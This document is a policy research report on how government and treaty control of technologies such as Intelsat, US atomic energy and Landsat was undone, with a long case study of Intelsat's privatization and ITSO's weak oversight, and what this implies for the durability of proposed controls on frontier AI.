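# How state and international control of strategic technologies has been undone, and what this implies for control of advanced AI

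## What does it mean to undo state or international control of a technology?

Governments have several times owned, pooled or monopolized a technology they thought too important to leave to the market. The United States built synthetic rubber plants during the Second World War and made atomic energy a state monopoly afterward. Treaty organizations ran the first global communications satellite networks. In these cases and a handful of others, control later ended when governments sold the assets, let competitors in, or stopped using powers they still had by law. Here, *unwinding* means any process that ends such control or leaves it without effect.

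Some researchers want governments to take control of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, to get through a dangerous period. The history of state and international control of other technologies bears on whether government control of AI would last as long as the danger.

Proposals for international control of advanced AI would need that control to last a long time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until developers can build it safely. They think this could take decades. The draft treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organization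 Forethought, would instead set up a multinational project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would have to replace the treaty's initial arrangements within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first. Either plan could easily have to survive several changes of government in every member country.

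### The acute risk period

The *acute risk period* is the usual name for the time when advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe and adequate protections are not yet in place. It ends once those protections are in place, even if AI has not become weaker.

An early use of the term comes from a 2017 fundraising post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI (2017) worked backward from a good long-run future for humanity. To choose that future without haste, people would need a stable period in which to improve their judgment and solve the remaining technical problems. Somebody would first have to end the acute risk period, because MIRI expected irreversible decisions made under severe time pressure to turn out catastrophically badly. MIRI thought the most likely way to end it was a "risk-mitigating technology" that a careful project would develop with the help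 of an early AGI, one with only the capabilities needed for the job.

MIRI's more recent proposals would end the period differently. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the institute's Technical Governance Team, favors a global halt on frontier AI until the field has justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. In the 2017 account, a project ends the period by taking some action, whereas in the 2025 account it ends when a science has matured enough, and experts could disagree for years about whether that has happened. The later condition is much harder to write into a law or treaty, since officials would have to decide whose confidence counts.

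Some writers use the term more broadly. LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period*, a short wiki entry on an online forum, includes the danger of nuclear war and defines the period as ending when humanity has spread across the stars and no single act could destroy everyone. No treaty organization could plausibly be expected to last that long, and the AI proposals do not require one to. The narrower meaning, tied to AI and to protections against it, is the useful one for comparing how long a danger lasts with how long a control lasts.

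### Four things "control" can mean

A government that controls a technology may own the assets, operate them, hold an exclusive legal right over the activity, or oversee others who carry it out. Control is *nationalized* when one state owns the assets, operates them or holds the exclusive right. It is *internationalized* when several states hold these same powers jointly, usually through a treaty organization. Oversight alone is weaker than either, but it often remains after the other powers have ended.

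All four have come up in the debate over AI. Ownership came up in the summer of 2026, when President Trump talked of the federal government taking stakes in AI companies and OpenAI reportedly offered it 5%. That stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, according to press reports quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the idea. A stake of that size would give the government a share of any profits but, on its own, very little say over what the company trains.

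Operating a technology is a much bigger step. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin et al., 2024) describes a strategy in which the United States or an allied coalition nationalizes AI laboratories, formally or in effect, to reach powerful AI before its rivals. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the US government should run such a project. It suggests ways to make one less dangerous, including a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or refuse the training of new models.

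A government may be able to keep everyone else from developing a technology, as an exclusive right would, without passing a ban. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the executive compel companies to accept national defense contracts and direct the distribution of scarce materials, services and facilities. The government could use it to take up so much of the available computing power that nobody outside its own project could train a frontier model, while leaving the companies in private hands. The courts and Congress might not allow this, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that its feasibility is contested.

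Oversight is the form of control that the US government has begun to exercise over advanced AI. In June 2026 the administration temporarily cut off public access to Fable, then Anthropic's newest model, and OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. The government owned neither model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a licensing regime in practice. In early August the government reportedly settled a "voluntary framework" for developers of such systems and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

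A single scheme can divide these powers among different parties. Under Forethought's plan, the international project would own the models and the intellectual property, while one or more private companies would develop the models under contract. Member countries would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training a model). They would also accept checks that their own systems could not meaningfully automate AI research. The companies would therefore operate the technology, the project would own and oversee it, and the project's exclusive right would depend on the members' promise not to train frontier models elsewhere.

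The four powers can also end at different times, as US atomic energy shows. Congress ended the government's exclusive right to reactors in 1954 and mandatory state ownership of nuclear fuel in 1964. The government kept enriching uranium until 1998, and a federal commission still licenses and inspects privately run plants. One can therefore defend several dates for the end of state control of atomic energy in the United States, or argue that it hasn't ended.

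For AI, the important question is which of the powers provides the protection. If the main danger comes from reckless training runs outside an official project, a government could sell every data center it owned and lose little safety, provided it kept the exclusive right and the means to enforce it. Giving up the exclusive right but keeping the data centers would remove that protection, even though the government would still appear to be in control.

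In this report, an *AI handoff* is any transfer of control over frontier AI between companies, states and international bodies. A company may hand its models to a government, a government may pass them to a treaty organization, and either may later hand them back. Most people writing about AI in 2026 use "handoff" differently. LessWrong's *Handoff* defines it as a group of humans granting AIs a position of trust, decision-making power, or both. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo (2026) says that people hand off trust when the AIs could do them great harm if they chose to, and hand off decisions when humans in practice just approve what the AIs recommend. An AI handoff as defined here changes which people and institutions are in charge, so a state could take over every AI laboratory in the country without giving an AI system any authority.

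### How control unwinds

The most visible form of unwinding is *privatization*, a sale in which the state or treaty organization transfers its assets or operations to a private company, called the *successor company*. Governments often attach *public service obligations* to the transfer, which are duties to keep providing services that the market might not, such as distress calls at sea. They may also leave behind a *residual oversight body*, a public organization that checks whether the company meets those duties. A sale normally has a contract and a date, so there is little doubt about when it happened.

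Repeal ends the state's monopoly, either because a legislature abolishes the exclusive right or because it lets a temporary one expire. The state may keep owning and running everything it had before, but it can no longer stop others from doing the same work.

An organization can also lose control of a technology while keeping its assets and charter, because competitors enter the field. A member government may license a rival, for example, or engineers may find another way to do the job. The organization still makes decisions, but they determine less and less of what happens in the field. AI controls could weaken in a similar way. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but they expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at that scale more capable over time, possibly much more. The limit could stay in force unchanged while models trained below it became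 more dangerous. This is one reason they would also restrict some AI research.

Disuse is the hardest form to see from outside. The powers remain in law, but officials stop using them or routinely approve every request. There may be no vote, announcement or clear date. A secret framework makes disuse even harder to detect, because outsiders who don't know what the government can demand of AI developers cannot tell when it has stopped demanding it.

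These forms overlap. Competition may weaken an organization for years before its owners agree to sell, and repealing a monopoly may leave a state business that nobody in government wants to keep funding.

A state occasionally takes back control of a technology when a private operator fails to cover its costs or to serve the public users who depended on the old service, as the United States did with its Landsat earth-observation satellites. To do this, a government needs money, staff and legal authority when the operator fails. It also needs something it can take back. A government can take over a satellite again, but it cannot recall every copy of an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) after a company has published them.

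Forethought's draft already includes a possible way to undo international control. The project's members could vote to transfer its intellectual property, and the ability to commercialize it, to a private company. Forethought treats this as a major decision, which would need a two-thirds majority of votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States, with 52% of the equity, could block the transfer but could not approve it alone.

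### The cases

The historical evidence comes from eight cases. Intelsat, the satellite organization, has the most direct link to AI policy because Forethought based its plan for international AGI governance mainly on it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce, so a commercial organization is a better guide than the Manhattan Project (the wartime program that built the atomic bomb) or the physics laboratory CERN. Intelsat's members later privatized it.

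The *founding rationale* in the table is the threat, rivalry, shortage or other need that persuaded governments to take or pool control.

| Technology | Controller | Founding rationale | Dates of control | Form of unwinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | Intelsat, a treaty organization | A single worldwide network under Western leadership during the Cold War | 1964–2001 | Entry of competitors, then privatization |
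| Satellite communications for ships | Inmarsat, a treaty organization | Reliable distress and safety calls at sea | 1979–1999 | Privatization |
| Uranium enrichment | US government | The atomic bomb | 1940s–1998 | Sale |
| Nuclear fuel supply | Euratom, the European atomic energy community | Fear of a uranium shortage | 1960 to today, on paper | Disuse |
| Earth-observation satellites (Landsat) | US government | Surveys of land and natural resources from orbit | 1972–1985, and again from 1992 | Transfer to a private operator, then return to the state |
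| Synthetic rubber | US government | Japan's capture of the main rubber-growing regions | 1942–1955 | Sale |
| Radio | US Navy | Security of communications in the First World War | 1917–1920 | Expiry of wartime powers |
| Atomic energy | US government | Keeping the materials and secrets of the bomb from other states | 1946–1964 | Repeal in stages |

The dates mark the main period of ownership, operation or exclusive rights. They exclude oversight that continued afterwards, and in several cases one form of control had ended well before the closing year.

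The table includes only cases in which control ended or lost its force, so it can show how that happens but not how often. The fact that all eight controls were undone therefore doesn't show that control of AI would probably be undone too. The table excludes controls that have lasted, such as states' hold on nuclear weapons since 1945 and the US military's operation of the GPS satellites.

Because the list includes only cases where control ended, it also limits what we can conclude about causes. If competitors appeared before most of these endings, competition may well have helped cause them, but we would need to check whether competitors appeared just as often where governments kept control. To estimate how often pooled control ends, we would also have to count the organizations that survived.

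The eight cases are also not fully independent. Five involve the US government acting alone, and the enrichment business grew out of the same program as the wider atomic monopoly. A single change in political attitudes in Washington could explain several of the cases.

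## How did Intelsat pass from a treaty organization to a private company?

Intelsat is one of three cases in which several governments shared control, so no single legislature could end that control. But the United States did more than any other member to build the organization and to undo it. In 1985 it began licensing private competitors over the objections of every other member, and in 2000 Congress threatened to shut Intelsat out of much of the American market unless it became an independent company. By then, though, Intelsat's members had voted to privatize it, and fiber-optic cables carried most overseas telephone traffic to and from the United States.

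### The founding bargain

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites, and AT&T, its dominant telephone company, wanted to build its own international system. The US government preferred a network that would also reach poor countries, where the government was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with a mandate to find foreign partners, and the partners signed interim agreements in August 1964.

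Each member's votes matched its share of the costs, which negotiators set using estimates of telephone traffic. The treaty's annex lists a US share of 61.0% (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). Forethought gives 60.1%, probably because two digits were swapped. Later members could together hold at most 17%, taken proportionally from the founders' shares, so the US share could not fall below about 50.6%.

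The United States still needed allies for fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite. The votes in favor had to exceed the US vote by at least 12.5 points, which in practice meant winning over some Europeans. If the members failed to agree within sixty days, some of these decisions needed a margin of only 8.5 points, exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia.

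In return for such favorable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate them later. The definitive agreements took effect in 1973 and considerably reduced American power. Every country had one vote in the Assembly of Parties, the governments' main body, and substantive decisions needed two-thirds of the votes. On the Board of Governors, which ran the business, votes still depended on how much each member used the satellites, but no governor could cast more than 40% of them, according to the text in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981). COMSAT also had to give up management of the system by 1979.

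Both agreements committed the members to a single global commercial system. The treaty that permanently established INTELSAT (1971) also required it to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service. Revenue from busy routes, such as those across the North Atlantic, could therefore help pay for service to small and remote countries. A rival that served only the busy routes could undercut Intelsat and leave it with the routes that were more expensive to serve.

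To prevent this, Article XIV(d) of the treaty required any member planning a separate international system to consult Intelsat first. The Assembly would then judge whether the new system would cause "significant economic harm." *Communication Breakdown*, a legal history of the privatization (Katkin 2005), calls this power a veto but doubts that Intelsat could have enforced it against a determined member. The treaty's list of the Assembly's powers describes these findings as recommendations, so the single global system lasted only as long as members chose to follow them.

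### How Intelsat lost its monopoly

Competitors first appeared with Intelsat's consent. Some members launched domestic satellites in the 1970s, and groups of members then planned regional systems to carry part of their international traffic. Intelsat approved Eutelsat, for western Europe, in 1979, and soon after approved Palapa in Southeast Asia and Arabsat in the Middle East. The Soviet Union's rival system, Intersputnik, had existed since 1971 but stayed small. In the early 1980s Intelsat was still the only organization that could connect all parts of the world by satellite.

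The American decision to allow global rivals was a much bigger threat. Companies had become interested in competing because satellite equipment was getting cheaper, demand was growing, and some operators of domestic satellites wanted international business, according to *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry* (Hecker, 2005), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. In November 1984 President Reagan determined that the national interest required separate international systems.

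Two months later Intelsat adopted a resolution urging its members not to take part in any separate system linking the United States and Europe. All 109 members except the United States supported it. But Intelsat never used the Article XIV(d) procedure to block such a system, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator, soon authorized the first one. In 1988 PanAmSat, a Connecticut company, launched the first private American satellite for international service.

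Fiber-optic cables probably hurt Intelsat even more. AT&T completed the first one across an ocean in 1988, and the first trans-Pacific cable entered service in 1991. Katkin reports that by 1996, cables carried three times as much ordinary telephone traffic between the United States and countries overseas as satellites did, and six times as much traffic on lines leased to private customers. Article XIV(d) applied only to satellites and their supporting equipment, so even a veto that every member obeyed would not have saved Intelsat's telephone business from cables.

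The US government had anticipated this problem. In the 1960s, according to Forethought, it pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it would prefer satellites to new cables wherever both were practicable. A government can hold back a substitute this way for a while, but only if it still wants the original project to succeed, and by the 1980s the US government no longer wanted to protect Intelsat.

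By 1999, Intelsat owned seventeen of the more than 200 commercial communications satellites in geosynchronous orbit. Satellite counts are a crude measure of market share, since some satellites carry far more traffic than others, but they show how far the field had moved from a single global system.

The equal-rates rule made competition more costly for Intelsat. When rivals forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor countries too, where it faced less competition and could have charged much more. Forethought considers this one reason developed countries stopped supporting the organization. It also cites the end of the Cold War, after which the United States had less need to win over developing countries with satellite service.

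The timing only partly fits the Cold War explanation. Reagan decided to let in American competitors in 1984, before the Cold War ended, so its end cannot explain that decision. It may help explain why so few American politicians in the 1990s wanted to keep the treaty organization once competition had arrived.

### Who wanted privatization

Intelsat's American competitors complained that it had a government's privileges. It paid no national income taxes, and courts could not hear lawsuits against it. When one would-be competitor brought an antitrust case against Intelsat and COMSAT, a federal appeals court ruled in 1991 that both were immune. Some of Intelsat's investors could also protect their investment by keeping rivals out. Each member country designated a *signatory*, usually the state telephone company, to put up its share of the capital, and some signatories also issued satellite licenses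 in their own countries.

Intelsat's managers also wanted privatization, but for nearly the opposite reason. They thought its treaty status was a handicap. Conny Kullman, the director general, told a Senate subcommittee in 1998 that Intelsat had to serve every point on the globe, charge everyone equally and negotiate decisions among its 143 members. It could sell only satellite capacity, while its competitors could offer complete services to end users. The Board of Governors later listed seven reasons why the structure could not last. They included slow decisions that competitors could watch being made, owners' unlimited liability for the organization's debts, and a lack of access to stock markets.

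These complaints are compatible, because immunity from tax and lawsuits was valuable but did not help Intelsat raise money or change its prices quickly. Some of the people making the case also had a financial interest. In 1999, the head of Lockheed Martin's telecommunications business told senators that Intelsat's structure might be a greater threat to Intelsat than to its competitors. Lockheed was then waiting for permission to buy all of COMSAT, Intelsat's largest shareholder.

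Developing countries had the most to lose from privatization. For some of them, Intelsat was the only link to the rest of the world, and their traffic was too small to interest Intelsat's competitors. They feared that a private company would raise their prices or stop serving them.

They also had some bargaining power. In November 2000 the Assembly identified 69 member countries that were poor enough, or had few enough telephones, to qualify for special protection. That was nearly half the membership, and a little over a third of the votes could block a decision. This probably helps explain why the members agreed that the new company must keep serving such countries, at protected prices, and that a small treaty organization, ITSO, would remain to supervise it. (ITSO still exists, as ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) shows.)

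### How the ORBIT Act worked

Representative Thomas Bliley introduced a bill in 1997 to make Intelsat sell its satellites to private companies. The House passed it in 1998 by 403 votes to 16, but the Senate did not take it up. In 1999 Intelsat's Assembly resolved to turn the organization into a private company. Even so, in March 2000 Congress passed the *Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (2000), usually known as the ORBIT Act.

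Congress could not give orders to a treaty organization, but it could tell the FCC when to refuse Intelsat permission to do business in the United States. The Act therefore worked as a licensing test. The FCC had to decide whether Intelsat's privatization would harm competition in the American market, and Congress defined in some detail the kind of privatization that would pass:

- The new company had to operate independently, with no treaty privileges and no special access to orbital positions.
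- Its home country had to have effective competition laws and belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on basic telecommunications.
- Representatives of current or former signatories could not make up a majority of its board.
- It had to sell shares to the public and list them on a major stock exchange, which would substantially reduce the signatories' ownership.
- ITSO, the treaty organization that stayed behind, could not own any of it.

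Intelsat had until April 1, 2001, to privatize. Its public share offering was to follow around October 1 of that year, though the FCC could postpone it until as late as the end of 2002.

If Intelsat failed the test, the FCC had to restrict or refuse its "non-core" services to, from or within the United States, which meant everything except ordinary telephone calls and occasional-use television. Services that American security and public safety agencies needed were exempt. Until it privatized, Intelsat also could not offer certain new services, such as television broadcast directly to homes, and the US government would oppose its requests for orbital positions from which to provide them.

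Privatization also brought rewards. Intelsat would be free to compete for domestic US traffic, and Congress would lift several old restrictions on COMSAT.

A less prominent section put pressure on individual governments. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to list the Intelsat members outside the WTO that did not support a pro-competitive privatization. The FCC could then stop American telephone companies from paying carriers in those countries more than the cost of completing a call. Those payments could be well above cost, so a government that opposed the plan in the Assembly risked losing revenue.

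### Did American law force the decision?

Katkin's summary says that Congress mandated the privatization in 2000, but the chronology in the same article shows that Intelsat had already begun the process. Its Assembly resolved to privatize in 1999. In January 2000, two months before the mandate became law, a new Delaware company owned by Intelsat's signatories applied for American licenses to run the satellites. The State Department warned that legislation was now unnecessary and might be counterproductive. Representative John Dingell pointed out that Congress could not simply impose its will on 143 other countries.

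But the members knew what Congress might do. The House had passed Bliley's bill by a huge majority the year before the Assembly's decision, and American diplomats had been pressing for privatization for years. The threat of legislation may have influenced the Assembly's vote even though the Act came later. Intelsat's managers also wanted to leave the treaty structure, so there is no good way to tell how much difference the threat made.

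American influence came mainly from the size of the US market. The United States had one vote in the Assembly, but 22% of Intelsat's traffic in 1999 began or ended in the country. The Board of Governors recommended licensing most of the fleet in the United States, with Britain as a backup if the American terms worsened. Intelsat could have moved its licenses to Britain fairly easily, but it could not have replaced its American traffic.

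In August 2000 the European Commission questioned whether the Act was compatible with American WTO obligations, and warned that the European Union might file a dispute if the United States used the Act against European interests. Intelsat then privatized largely on the terms Congress wanted, so the United States never had to carry out the threat in the Act, and nobody tested its legality.

The ORBIT Act seems to have affected the timing and terms of privatization more than the decision to privatize. The Assembly had already accepted that the new company would have no treaty privileges and would answer to a national regulator. Congress added fixed dates and a detailed plan for changing the ownership. Intelsat missed the first date by three and a half months and never held the public offering.

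The 1984 decision is a better example of one member forcing the others to act, because the United States went ahead even though every other government in Intelsat opposed it.

### The transfer and the missing share offering

Intelsat's Assembly approved the final terms unanimously in November 2000. On July 18, 2001, Intelsat transferred its satellites and nearly all of its other assets and liabilities to Intelsat Ltd., a holding company in Bermuda. The assets were worth about $3 billion. A Delaware subsidiary, Intelsat LLC, held the American licenses for most of the fleet.

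The members transferred the satellites to the private company more than three years before the amendments to the treaty took effect. Two-thirds of the members had to ratify the amendments, and the ninety-sixth and last country needed did so only in September 2004. The amendments took effect that November.

Privatization changed Intelsat's legal form at once but left it with mostly the same owners. Signatories received shares in proportion to their investment. COMSAT got 21.8%, India's international telephone company 5.4% and France Telecom 4.2%. GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004) calculates that former signatories owned 86.1% of the new company on its first day and 76.6% in May 2004. The 2004 figure falls to 54.8% if COMSAT is excluded because its new parent had never been a signatory.

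State ownership of Intelsat had become a minority interest before the treaty organization transferred any satellites to Intelsat Ltd. In 2000, 63 private signatories held about 70% of the equity, and 80 government-owned signatories held the other 30%.

Congress wanted a public share offering partly because telephone companies that still owned part of Intelsat had a reason to choose it over other satellite operators. But the FCC and Congress postponed the deadline for the offering, first to the end of 2002 and eventually to June 2005. The FCC cited poor market conditions for the extensions it granted. Intelsat registered an offering in March 2004 and withdrew it in May.

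That August, Intelsat's board agreed to sell the whole company to a consortium of four private investors. The sale would remove the former signatories as owners but would not put any shares on a stock exchange. In October Congress amended the Act so that Intelsat could skip the public offering if it reduced the signatories' ownership in another way. The investors completed the purchase on January 28, 2005, for $5 billion, including $2 billion in assumed debt. Intelsat appears to have borrowed much of the $3 billion in cash days earlier. In April the FCC ruled that the sale met the Act's final ownership requirement.

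Intelsat passed from a treaty organization to private equity in less than four years, and later went through bankruptcy. Congress kept one restriction on its ownership, which barred former signatories from buying back control. Katkin suggests that the restriction also served American foreign policy, because US defense officials had objected to using commercial satellite systems in which Iraq and Iran held stakes.

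The FCC was also flexible about the Act's penalties. In December 2003 it warned that it would revoke Intelsat's American authorizations if the company missed the deadline for its offering. In March 2004 Intelsat bought four satellites that already carried television directly to American homes, a service the Act still prohibited it from providing. The FCC gave Intelsat 180 days to stop and later added another 180. The sale to the private investors closed before the extended deadline, and Intelsat kept the business.

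### What GAO found about competition

Congress had passed the Act to open up the satellite market, so in 2004 it asked GAO whether companies now found it easier to do business abroad. GAO interviewed five satellite companies and six experts, who were scholars and lawyers. All five companies and four of the experts thought access to foreign markets had improved over the previous decade. All five companies and four experts credited agreements under the WTO, whose members had committed in the late 1990s to opening their telecommunications markets. Two companies and one expert pointed to the sale of state telephone companies.

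Only one company thought the ORBIT Act itself had improved access. It argued that breaking the ownership link between Intelsat and state-owned or monopoly telephone companies had encouraged the telephone companies to consider other suppliers. Several people GAO interviewed thought access was already improving when Congress passed the Act.

This is plausible because the United States could close its own market to Intelsat but had only indirect ways to open other countries' markets, whereas the WTO commitments bound those countries directly. Still, GAO based its finding on the opinions of a small group, some of whom competed with Intelsat, rather than on prices or market shares. Hecker's testimony in April 2005 reached the same conclusion, but it drew on the 2004 interviews and so adds no independent evidence. The finding also covers only access to markets, so it does not show whether the Act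 made Intelsat privatize sooner.

The five companies still saw obstacles in 2004. Some governments favored domestic satellites, controlled broadcast content or took a long time to approve licenses. Intelsat also had customers who had dealt with it for decades and owned equipment that would be expensive to replace. None of the companies knew of any attempt by Intelsat to shut competitors out of a foreign market. Intelsat remained the only satellite provider in some countries, generally because there was too little traffic to attract a competitor.

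## Has the body left to oversee Intelsat been able to enforce its public duties?

The public duties that Intelsat took on when it became a private company have survived a bankruptcy and several changes of owner. But the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), which was left to supervise the company, has had little success enforcing them. ITSO depends on Intelsat for its budget and information, and from 2019 Intelsat withheld much of both. It is harder to say whether this harmed anyone, because satellite service kept spreading.

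### What ITSO protects

ITSO has 149 member states and an office in Washington, but it has no satellites. Katkin pointed out in 2005 that, for the first time since 1971, the public organization responsible for connecting every country could not provide the service itself. The Assembly of Parties still meets about every two years, and a director general runs ITSO between meetings.

ITSO's main job is to see that the company follows three "core principles," set out in ITSO's *Annual Report 2025*. The company must maintain global coverage and connect any countries that want to be connected. It must serve its "lifeline" customers, in countries that qualified for special protection when Intelsat was privatized. And it must give access to its system without discrimination.

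ITSO also looks after what its members call their *common heritage*, the orbital positions and accompanying radio frequencies that the old treaty organization spent years securing. Member states still regard the positions as partly theirs because they let Intelsat's claims take priority over those of their own national and regional satellites. But the United States and Britain hold the formal registrations with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. Those two governments license the company to use the positions, and ITSO can only tell them what its members think.

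Intelsat's American licenses give ITSO some indirect protection. ITSO (2006) petitioned the FCC to tie them to the core principles and to bind any successor, and the FCC modified the licenses in 2008. According to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), any company that takes over the licenses must also sign up to Intelsat's agreement with ITSO. Selling the business therefore doesn't by itself end the duties. But the condition doesn't set ITSO's budget or specify how much the company must disclose.

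In 2007, ITSO's members amended the treaty to add another safeguard. If the company went bankrupt, or gave up or misused an orbital position, another operator could use the position after accepting the same duties. The amendment took almost ten years to enter into force. Intelsat went bankrupt three years after that, but in October 2025 an ITSO working group was still considering how to put the amendment into practice.

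### The Public Services Agreement

The Public Services Agreement of July 2001 sets out the company's duties to ITSO. Conny Kullman signed it for both sides, as director general of the treaty organization and as chief executive of the new company. He stepped down as director general immediately afterward. ITSO's incoming director general, Ahmed Toumi, who would have to supervise the company, did not sign. The 143 member governments of the time had settled the terms among themselves, without either side negotiating them.

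Article 3 requires the company to report to ITSO at least once a year, with "sufficient information to demonstrate" that it is meeting its obligations. ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining All Terms of Reference* (2025), a paper from the working group, criticizes the article as vague about what this information should be. After the Assembly discussed the matter in 2006, Intelsat agreed to a more specific list that included network plans, customer numbers, revenue and quality of service. Intelsat later stopped supplying everything on the list.

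Article 4 deals with the lifeline contracts, in which the company promised qualifying customers continued service at protected prices. The last of these contracts expired in 2019, so the whole article now concerns contracts that no longer exist. But service to lifeline customers is still one of the core principles, and ITSO's *DG Contribution on WG Recommendations* (2026) still asked for "appropriate measures" to ensure the company kept serving them.

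For the first twelve years, ITSO drew on an annuity fund that dated from the privatization, so it didn't need the company to approve its budget each year. From 2013 the company had to pay ITSO directly. ITSO's director general and the company's chief executive were to negotiate the amount "in good faith," based on what ITSO had spent in those twelve years. But the agreement set no minimum, and the working group considers this room for negotiation ITSO's main weakness.

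Disputes between ITSO and the company go to arbitration under Article 6. A $500,000 contingency fund was supposed to cover ITSO's costs, but under the agreement the company could be asked to replenish it only once. The working group also lists as a weakness that the agreement has no enforcement mechanism. ITSO cannot fine the company for failing to report or pay, but it can start an arbitration if it can afford to.

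The company has no right to end the agreement, which lasts as long as the treaty does. Article 12 also binds the company's successors. But ITSO can't amend the agreement without the company's consent, so it could not close these gaps on its own. Intelsat could therefore carry out the agreement badly with few consequences, even though it could not easily leave it.

A similar arrangement seems to have worked better at Eutelsat, the European satellite organization that also became a company. Its oversight body and the operator have amended their agreement seven times since 2001. The working group credits their good relationship. This suggests that such agreements can work when the company cooperates, but an oversight body most needs its powers when the company does not cooperate.

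### The funding dispute

After the annuity fund ended, ITSO and Intelsat signed two three-year funding deals covering 2013 to 2019, and ITSO's annual funding reached about $1.8 million, up from $1.3 million in 2001. In July 2019, Intelsat cut the funding drastically without ITSO's consent, according to a report by ITSO's director general, *Informe de la Directora General sobre el Convenio de Financiamiento* (2026). In 2025 the working group wrote that ITSO still did not know why Intelsat had given up multi-year deals.

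ITSO lived on its reserves while it tried to negotiate. In November 2019 it asked the International Chamber of Commerce to arbitrate its claim for two years of funding, and it also sought the data it needed to supervise Intelsat. In March 2020 the arbitrators ordered Intelsat to pay $101,000 immediately, according to an ITSO court filing cited in Advanced Television's *Intelsat upsets ITSO with non-payment*. That would have covered about three weeks of ITSO's 2019 budget.

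Intelsat then filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes its debts. The bankruptcy halted the arbitration. Space Intel Report wrote that ITSO asked the bankruptcy court to let the case continue, but ITSO never got a final ruling from the arbitrators.

Most accounts of the dispute come from ITSO. Intelsat gave its own account in a June 2020 court filing, summarized in Advanced Television's *Intelsat rejects ITSO claim* (2020). Intelsat said that ITSO had padded its budget, had only a narrow supervisory role, and had built up more than $800,000 in reserves. Intelsat also objected to paying for expensive trips to Davos, according to *Intelsat vs ITSO court hearing delayed* (Forrester, 2020).

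Intelsat may have had a point about ITSO's role. The working group acknowledges that ITSO did things the treaty did not necessarily specify, such as training more than 2,700 people since 2010. But ITSO would have spent $800,000 in only about five months at its 2019 rate, and Intelsat had an obvious interest in defining its supervisor's role narrowly. Complaints about travel also don't explain why Intelsat withheld information about its own services.

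ITSO got through the bankruptcy on a series of short-term settlements. In 2021 and 2022, during the worst of the crisis, some member states gave it about $111,000 to keep it running. The working group treats this money as a debt, while the director general's report describes it as voluntary contributions. ITSO's previous director general had said that Intelsat would repay the members, but as of February 2026 nobody had repaid them. ITSO also owed its legal adviser $19,750. The arbitration had used up the contingency fund, which the two sides had reset at about $620,000 in 2013.

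Intelsat left bankruptcy in February 2022, but its relationship with ITSO did not recover. In early July 2025 it agreed to pay ITSO $850,000 for the year, plus $149,000 for costs related to the Assembly, in a negotiation ITSO describes as "take it or leave it." The total was $356,000 less than the budget the Assembly had approved. Intelsat's 2024 revenue was $2.0 billion, or about $356,000 every hour and a half, so the amount alone can hardly explain why it was unwilling to pay.

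ITSO's lack of information was at least as damaging. In its report for 2025, after 24 years of supervising Intelsat, ITSO said it "was unable to assess" whether the company had fully met its public service obligations because Intelsat had provided limited information.

### Could a bankrupt Intelsat have dropped its duties?

During the bankruptcy, Intelsat also claimed that it could reject the Public Services Agreement altogether. US law lets a bankrupt company escape *executory contracts*, with the court's approval, to give it a better chance of recovering. These are roughly contracts where both sides still have important things left to do. In a long-term supply contract, for example, the supplier still owes deliveries and the customer still owes payment.

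A company that rejects such a contract must reject all of it, and then stops carrying it out. The other side gets a claim for damages, but usually has to wait with the company's other unsecured creditors and may recover only part of the money. For ITSO, a damages claim would have been a very poor substitute, because its members wanted continued service and oversight, which are hard to value in dollars.

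ITSO replies in *Análisis jurídico* (2026), written by its outside legal adviser. Most US courts treat a contract as executory only if a serious failure by either side would excuse the other from performing. The adviser argues that the agreement fails this test because the treaty would still require ITSO to supervise the company even if the company stopped reporting and paying.

The adviser also argues that the agreement is a way of imposing treaty obligations on the company rather than an ordinary commercial contract. The two sides never bargained with each other, and Kullman signed for both before ITSO had taken up its new role. According to the analysis, the company also gave ITSO nothing of value.

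This argument is weaker. ITSO's own annual report describes the company's public duties as part of an exchange for the satellites and the use of the orbital positions, which sounds a lot like a bargain. Questioning Kullman's authority to sign is also risky for ITSO, because its right to arbitration comes from the document he signed. ITSO might do better to accept that there was a bargain and argue that it completed the main part of its side by handing over the satellites in 2001. That would also be an argument against treating the contract as executory.

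Intelsat never carried out its threat, so no court decided the question, and a future owner could make the same claim. The FCC's license condition may have deterred Intelsat, since abandoning the agreement could have put its American licenses at risk. Advanced Television's *Intelsat bankruptcy* (2024) reports that the bankruptcy court closed the case in June 2024.

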